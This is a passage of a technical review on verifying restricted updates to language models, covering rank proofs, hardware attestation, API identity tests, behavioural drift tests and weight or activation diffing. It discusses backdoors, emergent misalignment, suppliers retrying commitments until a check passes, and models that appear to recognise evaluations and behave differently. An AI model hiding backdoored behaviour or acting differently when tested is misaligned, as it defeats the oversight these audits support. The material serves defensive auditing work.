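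The other detail is that the prototype derives its random vectors by hashing the supplier's own messages, which avoids a round of communication. A dishonest supplier can get new vectors by committing to the same weights again with a new secret number, and can repeat this until the test passes. Even if the test did reject 99.6% of oversized updates, one would pass after about 250 attempts on average. To prevent this, the customer should choose the vectors after receiving the commitments.

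### Rounding and exact rank

The rank proof can catch small violations. In another of Shang and Chen's tests, a supplier claimed a rank of 8 but added eight more components with small singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches its main directions). All 500 attempts failed verification.

The same strictness creates a problem for honest suppliers who merge an adapter into the stored weights. Suppose the weights can take only whole-number values and a rank-1 adapter adds the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.6). After rounding, the stored change has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), so its rank is 2. In a large matrix, the rounding errors follow no low-rank pattern, so the stored difference will usually have close to full rank. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix of weights near 0.02, bf16 rounding can add an error with a Frobenius norm of about 0.13, spread over all directions.

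An exact rank proof would therefore reject most honest merged updates. The GPT-2 result doesn't settle the matter, because Shang and Chen report an "effective rank" of exactly 8, calculated from singular values. Effective rank usually ignores singular values below some cut-off, whereas the proof doesn't ignore any.

The simplest solution is to keep the adapter separate and commit to its two thin matrices, whose shapes limit the rank of the change. A supplier who has to merge the adapter into the model would need a combined proof that the change is a low-rank matrix plus a remainder no larger than the rounding error in each entry. Shang and Chen leave updates that mix number formats to future work.

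### What a valid proof still allows

Even a perfect proof of an update's rank or norm doesn't show how the updated model will behave. Shang and Chen write that the method "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves." They still expect it to make attacks harder, because they think inserting a hidden backdoor or removing safety training usually requires larger or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning.

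Evidence from restricted updates gives reason to doubt this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which would pass a rank-8 policy. Shang and Chen suggest setting the norm limit at two to three times the size of a normal update. An evenly spread change of 1.5 times that limit, or 3 to 4.5 times the normal size, would still pass the 40-vector test about 87% of the time. The proofs are more useful for enforcing a restriction that an existing bound depends on, such as no changes before the output matrix.

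### From the approved file to the running model

A supplier could prove that an update is low-rank and then serve a different model. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A processor with a secret key from its manufacturer hashes the software and data it loads and signs the result. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. According to *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on identifying models from their answers, Cai and colleagues found simple comparisons of outputs unreliable because outputs from honest servers also vary, and they recommended attestation partly for this reason.

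Attestation supports a claim about parameters only if the processor hashes the weights as well as the serving program. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the attested machine, or the provider could attest one server and send requests to another. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. If those conditions hold, attestation connects the signed list of tensors to the model that produced a particular answer.

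A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would remove the need to trust the hardware. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. They also describe TOPLOC, which uses a special kind of hashing to reduce the overhead but still needs the provider's cooperation.

### Testing an API from outside

Without that cooperation, an auditor can only send prompts to the provider's API and study the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test of whether samples from the API and from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues applied the test to Llama endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. *One Token Is Enough* reports that a third of the endpoints they audited differed from the reference weights.

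The test measures how often two replies have the same token at the same position. If two replies from the same sample agree at 30% of positions on average, and two from different samples agree at 20%, the discrepancy is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The discrepancy should be close to zero if both samples come from the same model.

Log probabilities give much more information per request than text does. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over repeated requests and compare the averages from two periods. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the measurements between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original one.

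The experiment covered 290 altered versions of five small models. The score in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

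LoRA updates were the hardest to detect. After 256 training steps, LoRA had moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 250 times less than full training had. But both used the same learning rate, and developers usually set a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect. The choice of "x" as the prompt is a more basic limitation, because if an update changes only one row of the output matrix, the test will record almost no difference unless that row's token is likely to follow "x".

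Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the 37 cases don't show that any provider changed a model's parameters.

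Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. The later study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output token. It looks for prompts on which the two leading tokens are almost tied, since a tiny shift in the logits can then change the answer. If the gap between two logits is g and the temperature is T, the first token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), and a small change in g changes p at a rate of

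p(1 − p)/T

At a temperature of 0.1, the rate is 2.5 for a tie but only about 0.0005 for a gap of 1. This sensitivity makes near-ties useful for detecting changes, although it also prevents a logit bound from certifying some replies.

The researchers find such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. This confirms that the method can detect a complete replacement. On test models, it also detected a single step of fine-tuning fairly well, with a score of 0.87.

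A test this sensitive will also react to harmless changes in the serving system. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such changes while detecting providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical output. It then adjusts the temperature in the calculation to remove any shift common to all the replies, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations above normal. The threshold comes from 16 to 19 honest configurations with different temperatures, penalties and system prompts.

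*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing, adapted to allow for the same honest configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison. The method and the comparison both come from TokenRhythm, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

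The test's failures suggest that it could miss restricted updates. When Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform replaced Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, the test never detected a 10% substitution under ordinary user settings, and it detected a 25% substitution 7% of the time. Many restricted updates will change a model less than these two releases differ. A restricted update also normally affects every request, and the temperature adjustment could remove much of a small shift that all requests share.

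Other tests identify a model by stable traits. *KBF* (2026) asks for facts that a model only just recalls reliably and compares the answers with a reference. It found 7 of 28 endpoints on unofficial reseller services inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer, mostly expensive Claude models. This method is suited to detecting a wholesale swap, but a bias vector that weakens refusals without affecting factual recall could easily go undetected.

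If any of these tests is positive, an auditor has grounds to ask the provider for new hashes or an attestation. A negative result can't support the claim that only certain parameters changed, because an update to any part of the network might have little effect on the chosen prompts.

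## Testing the updated model against the tested one

For most updates to early biases, scattered weights or low-rank parts of a language model, no proof gives a useful limit on how far behaviour can drift, so the developer has to measure it. API identity tests can detect a change, but an envelope limits how far particular behaviours may move. The developer can run both models, so the simplest method is to give them the same prompts and compare their answers to each one.

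### Cases that used to be right

Overall accuracy can rise while some answers get worse. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) used the text model RoBERTa to sort voice-assistant requests into 60 kinds. When they had more training data, they updated the model in several ways, including BitFit, the bias-only method. With BitFit, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%, but for 2.5% of the requests the answer went from right to wrong. For a test set of 4,000 requests, these averages correspond to the following counts.

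| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model right | 3,172 | 100 | 3,272 |
| Tested model wrong | 140 | 588 | 728 |
| Total | 3,312 | 688 | 4,000 |

The 100 requests that went from right to wrong are called regressions, or negative flips. The accuracy score shows only the net gain of 40 correct answers. Training only the biases, a method called BitFit, did not reliably reduce regressions. On requests to a bank, BitFit turned 2.2% of cases from right to wrong, compared with 1.6% for continuing to train all the weights, which also gave higher accuracy.

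Published rates of negative flips use different denominators. Schumann and colleagues divide by all cases, which gives 100/4,000 = 2.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which would give 100/3,272 = 3.1%. It compares successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and each of five updates broke 10 to 17 of those. These releases changed the models far more than a restricted update would. But *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the overall gain is smaller, so an almost unchanged accuracy score is weak evidence that an update broke few cases.

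For requests whose answers should stay the same, the developer can count changes in both directions, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) does for compressed models. In the table, this count is 240, or 6%.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. The net gain of 40 has a standard error of about √240 ≈ 15, because only the 240 changed cases contribute to it. If the developer had given each model a different set of 4,000 requests, the standard error would have been about 34, and a gain of 40 could easily have arisen by chance.

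Both models can score the same stored reply token by token, even though most replies have no single right answer. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used this method to compare 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation distance between the models' predictions, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average distance of 0.01 would therefore correspond to a changed top token at about one position in a hundred. Compression narrowed the gap between the two most likely tokens about as often as it widened it. The ratio could differ for a restricted update, because training that favours particular tokens may not have this balanced effect.

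### How large a change a test can miss

When software samples tokens at random, even an unchanged model produces negative flips. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two runs will give a right answer followed by a wrong one 9% of the time. The developer therefore needs to run the tested model twice and measure how much its answers differ between runs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this null test on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after rank-16 LoRA updates. One set of questions tested whether the model would seek resources or influence that its task did not require. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

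This set had 30 questions, each phrased six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. Answers to different phrasings of the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan treated the set as 30 independent cases. Treating it as 180 would have overstated the result's precision.

Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 to limit false alarms to 5% and 0.84 to reach 80% detection. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A set of 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, far too coarse for an envelope with a tolerance of 1%. By the same rule, detecting a change of one point would take at least 11² × 35 ≈ 4,200 requests.

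When a test finds no significant drift, its results should therefore include how much drift could still be present. Kaplan gives the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the range is ±3. That is within a tolerance of 5 points but not 2.

In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misalignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, although the overall score did not move.

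### When no failures appear

Suppose an updated model answers 3,000 harmful requests and refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, ruling out a failure rate of p or higher at this confidence level takes about 3/p trials without a failure. A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed.

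| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The coding assistant's envelope allows it to comply with up to 1% of harmful requests in each of ten categories. Confirming one category's limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 test requests, provided the model complies with none of them. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, each category needs about 530.

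The trials must be independent draws from the inputs the claim covers. Ten phrasings of 300 questions do not amount to 3,000 independent trials.

A test with no failures is also weak evidence that a rare failure has not become more common. If an update raised the failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, a twentyfold increase, 3,000 trials would show no failures 55% of the time.

### A running bet against the updated model

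Fixing the number of prompts in advance can be wasteful, because a large change may be obvious after fifty. But a developer who checks an ordinary significance test after every answer will eventually get a false alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by turning the comparison into a series of bets. The test starts from the assumption that behaviour has changed by no more than a tolerance ε, and works as follows:

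1. Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each reply, such as its toxicity. Set ε and the permitted false-alarm rate α, usually 5%.
2. Start with a stake of 1.
3. Give both models the same prompt, and call the tested model's score b and the updated model's score b′.
4. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
5. If the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%, stop and report a change.
6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and take the next prompt.

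Here φ is a small neural network that learns which scores are more typical of the tested model. Its output must stay between −q and q, where q is less than ½, so the stake can never become negative. The software must fix φ before it reads the next pair of scores.

For example, let the score be 1 for a toxic reply and 0 for any other, with φ equal to −0.2 for toxic replies and 0.2 for the rest. If ε is zero, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 when only the updated model is toxic, shrinks by a factor of 0.6 when only the tested model is, and otherwise stays the same. If the two models are equally toxic overall, these gains and losses are equally likely, and the average factor is 1. Now suppose that only the updated model is toxic on 10% of prompts and only the tested model on 2%. The logarithm of the stake then grows by an average of

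0.1 ln 1.4 + 0.02 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.023

per prompt, and the stake reaches 20 after about 130 prompts.

The developer can stop at any time because the bet is never favourable while the drift stays within the tolerance. The test measures drift as the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) over all permitted φ. If that is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts such a game with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every prompt without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

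The test may not detect drift only slightly beyond the tolerance, even if φ learns well, although Richter and colleagues state that it will eventually detect any drift beyond the tolerance in that case. If ±0.2 are the limits on φ in the example, the drift is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.032. With a tolerance of 0.025, the logarithm of the stake changes by about 0.023 − 0.025 = −0.002 per prompt, so the stake tends to shrink, and no other permitted φ does better. The limit on false alarms still holds, but a developer who needs to detect a drift of 0.032 should set ε well below 0.032.

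The test also compares the overall distribution of scores, so regressions and improvements can cancel out. If the updated model becomes toxic on 5% of prompts and stops being toxic on another 5%, the stake does not grow. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt and counting the regressions would show the change.

### Results of the auditing test

Richter and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They weakened each model's safety training with a rank-16 LoRA update on unsafe answers and saved ten versions during the update. Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated the toxicity of the replies. With ε at zero, the test detected a change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, for versions that had moved further.

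To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test raised a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama and in none for Gemma or Mistral. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts, raised false alarms in two of 24 runs each for Llama and Gemma and in none for Mistral. These counts are too small to show much of a difference, so the proof is the better reason to prefer the betting test.

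In another experiment, they trained five versions of Llama, each on a different group of unrelated tasks. They set ε to 0.0038, the drift they had measured from changing only Llama's sampling settings. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a change in toxicity in all five versions. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

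Richter and colleagues also compared how well two different models translated. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For larger versions of the two models, it detected no difference after 600 prompts, although the average translation score was 0.079 for Llama and 0.123 for Aya. The tolerance was based on how much Llama's translations changed when examples were added to the prompt, which alone raised its score to 0.121. A tolerance based on an apparently harmless variation can therefore be too generous, so the developer should check how large a change it permits.

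### Choosing prompts and finding side effects

Testers often want to follow up a suspicious answer with similar prompts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends betting tests to allow this. At each step, the tester chooses a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total, then draws a prompt from it at random. The tester bets against the claim that every such group meets a required success rate.

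Suppose the envelope requires the model to refuse 99% of harmful requests, and the tester bets that the refusal rate for some group is only 90%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each refusal by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. Two failures in the first 18 prompts bring the stake to about 22, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues report that their procedures sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

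This test checks whether the updated model meets a fixed standard, so it does not measure drift. Failing it is strong evidence of a problem, but passing is weaker evidence of safety, because another tester might have chosen better groups.

A developer may also not know which behaviour to score. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model read about 20 pairs of replies to related prompts and propose a description of how the two models differ. Another language model then uses that description to try to tell which model wrote each reply in a new set. The method keeps only descriptions that pass this test, with a correction for the number tried.

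In one experiment, Llama 3 8B received ten rank-one edits, each meant to change a single fact. A benchmark based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no shift. But in longer replies, the edited model often strayed off topic to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned those places. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

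In another experiment, Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no confirmed differences when the prompts were about personality and values, but about ten, including more factual errors, when the prompts asked the model to continue text about people and other subjects. They warn that their method examines typical replies, so it may miss rare failures.

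### A budget for repeated updates

Every updated version has to be compared with the tested model, because small shifts add up. Twenty shifts of 0.01 in total variation distance can leave the last version 0.2 away from the tested model. The distance in Richter and colleagues' test can add up in the same way. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) compares each version with the previous one, which helps to identify the update that caused a shift but does not show the total shift from the tested model.

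Suppose an envelope allows the refusal rate on harmful requests to fall by at most 3 percentage points, and the developer agrees to investigate once the upper confidence limit on the fall exceeds 2 points. The record might look like this, with invented figures in percentage points:

| Update | Fall since previous version | Fall since tested model | Upper 95% limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
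| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Release |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Release |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | Release, but investigate before the next update |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | Do not release; keep update 3 |

A rule that allowed a fall of 1 point from the previous version would have passed all four updates. The decision should use the upper limit of the estimated fall, because a measured fall of 2.7 points leaves a substantial chance that the true fall exceeds 3. A margin of 0.5 points requires about 4,300 paired requests if the two models' outcomes differ on 4% of them.

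If the developer has proved a bound on the drift from each update, the record can also include the sum of those bounds. This sum is a guaranteed limit on the total drift, but it is usually higher than the actual drift because it ignores changes that cancel out. The developer should also measure how far the parameters have moved from those of the tested model. If ten updates each lengthen a bias vector by 0.1 in the same direction, the envelope's limit has to apply to the total length of 1.

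Testing many updates also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests twenty harmless updates separately at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Dividing the 5% among the twenty tests keeps that probability to at most 5%. In the betting test, the stake then has to reach 400 instead of 20. Because the stake grows exponentially under real drift, the number of prompts needed only doubles, from about 130 to 260 in the toxicity example.

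The envelope should also include rollback rules, such as a limit on the rate of negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required this rate to be either zero or at most a fixed constant. A limit of zero is reasonable for a short list of critical cases with repeatable answers. Where sampling is random, even the tested model could exceed zero, so the limit has to be higher than the rate from its null test.

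If a released version breaks a limit, the developer should return to the last version that met every limit, or to the tested model if no updated version did. Rolling back to an intermediate version does not reset the budget. Only a new full evaluation can do that, by establishing a new tested model as the starting point.

Schumann and colleagues suggest a partial rollback, which averages the old and new weights:

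θ = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new

On the voice-assistant requests, this reduced negative flips from 2.8% to 1.4% without lowering accuracy. Setting α = 0.5 would halve each of the 28 bias vectors added to Qwen2.5-7B, because they are all zero in the tested model. The result is another updated model, which needs its own tests. Sheng and Lu explore sending only the riskiest requests back to the old model, but no single warning sign worked best across tasks and updates.

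### Behaviour that the prompts do not reveal

A test can measure only the behaviour that its prompts bring out. If a harmful reply needs a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, 3,000 random prompts have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for such isolated changes, which include deliberate backdoors.

A model's settings can hide drift as effectively as the choice of prompts. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, it behaved almost the same as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often on the questions about resources and influence. On medical questions, 2% of its answers were harmful with reasoning and 42% without. Operators often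 shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the developer needs to test every setting the envelope covers.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Evidence on how recognition affects behaviour is mixed. Kaplan reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's experiments, drift was no lower on the prompts that looked most like tests, but this does not rule out an effect of recognition.

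Comparing two models removes the effect of test recognition only if it affects both in the same way. An update might make the model better at recognising tests, and its measured refusal rate could then rise even though it refused less often in ordinary use. Prompts drawn from real conversations reduce this risk, but a theoretical result shows that queries alone cannot, in general, rule out behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

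## Comparing the insides of the two models

Testing with prompts can miss a change that is present in the weights. After a restricted update, the developer has both models and knows which parameters differ, so they can also look for the change inside the network. For an added bias vector, this can take a single matrix multiplication, although the result is reliable only near the output.

### Reading a bias vector

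A token's logit rises when the final vector h moves in the direction of the token's row in the output matrix. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from inside the network, as if there were no later layers. Sinii and colleagues used it on the steering vectors they had trained on mathematics problems. For each vector b and each row w, they computed the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(b, w) = b · w / (‖b‖ ‖w‖)

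A value near 1 means that b strongly favours the token, and a negative value means that b suppresses it.

For each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took the 50 closest tokens and had OpenAI's o3 sort them into themes. The vector after layer 2 matched programming terms and the names of people and places. The one after layer 17 matched words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one after layer 30 matched "because", "therefore" and "however". These themes suit mathematical reasoning, but a language model can find a theme in almost any list of 50 words, so a developer should also have o3 sort the lists for some random vectors for comparison.

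In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues report a cosine of 0.37 between the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the token "To". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the highest cosine with any token was only 0.12. If the rows of the output matrix pointed in evenly spread directions, a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 with its closest token, because there are more than 100,000 tokens. The cosines are therefore clear evidence that the vector points towards a particular token in Qwen, but only weak evidence in Llama.

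The Qwen reading agrees with the vector's main effect, which was to make answers begin with "To". The logit lens could not have shown that "To" would appear at the start, because the vector is the same at every position. The vector's effect depends on how likely "To" already is as the next token.

The cosine also ignores the gains of the final normalisation and the lengths of the rows. For a bias b added after the last layer, the developer can do better by multiplying b by the gains and then by the output matrix. This gives the pattern of logit changes that b causes, and only the rescaling in the final normalisation depends on the text.

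### How later layers change the reading

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the output row for "To" is (1, 0) and the row for "So" is (0, 1). On its own, a bias of (2, 0) added after an early layer favours "To". But if a later layer reads the first entry, x₁, and adds (−x₁, x₁) to the stream, the bias changes that layer's output by (−2, 2). The total shift is then (0, 2), which favours "So".

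Trained models also transform these shifts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an early vector caused a shift in a distant later layer that was nearly perpendicular to the vector Sinii and colleagues had trained there. Yet by the end of the network, the vectors from all layers except the last caused average shifts with pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Vectors with different readings can therefore have similar average effects on the output.

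The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, partly corrects for this. For each layer, it estimates how a small change there would move the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. The result is a matrix J, and the developer reads Jb instead of b. In the two-entry example, J turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), which correctly reads as "So". In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) estimated these matrices from 300 short Wikipedia passages. The developer has to estimate them only once for the tested model. However, an average over ordinary text can hide an effect that occurs only in unusual text, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the bias gets larger.

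### Differences in activations

One can also run both models on the same text and subtract one residual stream from the other. If the developer has only added a bias vector at one layer, the difference straight after that layer is that vector, whatever the text. The comparison is more useful for biases in several layers, or for sparse and low-rank updates, because it measures their combined effect.

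Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They took 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training data and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the network. They converted these averages into likely tokens, and also added them to the updated model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary".

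The experiment covered 33 updated models, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their training had given them false facts, a secret word to hint at, a love of cats or emergent misalignment. An agent based on GPT-5 saw the readings, sent up to five prompts to both models and then described what the training had been for. A grader judged that it had identified at least the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but saw no readings. Detailed descriptions were rarer, at 30% and 1%. All 33 models had a purpose to find, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report a worrying purpose after a harmless update.

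The trace seems to come from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by shifting towards baking on all text, much as a bias vector would. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade fell below the level for naming even the broad purpose, although the models had still learned the false facts to varying degrees. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore works best for narrow updates, like the coding assistant's new library, and will often miss changes that come from varied data.

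It can also miss a rank-1 update, because the update's effect may be close to zero on unrelated text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar failure. Researchers had trained a Gemma model to treat its user as female, but this rarely showed in its replies to the 1,000 prompts they used. Neither comparison method found it, but both found other differences, which were real side effects of the training.

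### Crosscoders

An average difference blends every change into a few vectors. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes by training one dictionary on both models. Each entry, called a latent, has a strength fⱼ that depends on the text and a direction in each model, dⱼ in the tested model and dⱼ′ in the updated one:

tested stream ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

updated stream ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ′

Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given token, which makes each latent more likely to represent a single concept. If dⱼ is close to zero and dⱼ′ is not, the concept that latent j represents appears to be new in the updated model.

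A concept that appears new may not be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and showed how the usual training method produces false discoveries. The method penalises each latent by its strength times the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. At strength 1, a shared latent with length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of 2. Two separate latents, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, incur the same total penalty. The penalty therefore does not favour the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can appear as one old concept and one new one. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero in the model where the concept is weaker.

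This crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently new latents, but most were false discoveries by the researchers' own measure. Most of the new latents were genuine in a version called BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their lengths, so two latents use up more of the limit than one.

BatchTopK still missed much of the change. The researchers fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and tested two corrections. Adding everything the dictionary had captured reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 59% over whole replies. Adding instead the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary had failed to capture reduced the divergence by slightly more.

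Small updates are harder still, because a rare change adds little to the total error that training reduces. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and trains it to predict them directly. In each of ten narrowly trained models with up to 9 billion parameters, this method found a latent that matched the model's training and changed the relevant behaviour when added to the stream or subtracted from it. Older crosscoders found such a latent in four to six of the ten.

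Kassem and colleagues also report "false positive" rates of 40 to 60% for the older methods, but these are miss rates, because they are the shares of models in which a method found nothing useful. The new method selects three latents per model, and in most cases only the top one had any effect, which is a better indication of false alarms. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, no latent stood out. That test is too easy, because identical models have no differences to explain. A developer needs to know what the method finds after a harmless update. The developer also needs to train a new dictionary for each version, which took about 200 million tokens per pair of models in this study.

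### The main directions of a weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead of the activations. They subtract the old matrix from the new one and split the difference into rank-1 parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to its input direction v and writes along its output direction u. A rank-1 update baᵀ has only one part, and its u is b scaled to length 1. They keep the output directions of the 20 largest parts for each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. While the model runs, software records how closely the stream aligns with each direction and flags a conversation if any value falls outside the range seen so far.

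The table gives the results for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, and for models trained to forget a subject. A hit is a conversation that used the trigger or was about the forgotten subject.

| Update | Hits | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, fifth kind | 66.67% | 0.24% |
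| Backdoors from training all weights | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Forgetting harmful content in general | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan claim to flag 93 to 100% of backdoor uses, but their own results include one trigger for which the rate was 66.67%. They think this trigger did worse because its words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats. Other trigger words gave much better results.

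The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. After n similar conversations, the next has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for any one direction. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. Qwen2.5-7B would have 28 × 40 = 1,120 directions, so this bound would guarantee a rate below 1% only after about 224,000 conversations. These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how often a harmless update would look dangerous.

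The monitor also can't reveal a behaviour until somebody triggers it. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this by reading the output directions as tokens, which requires no conversations. They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales, and varied the training to get 12 test cases. A refined J-lens placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12. The researchers already knew which word to look for, so this result measures how informative the readings are, not how well they would work as a detector.

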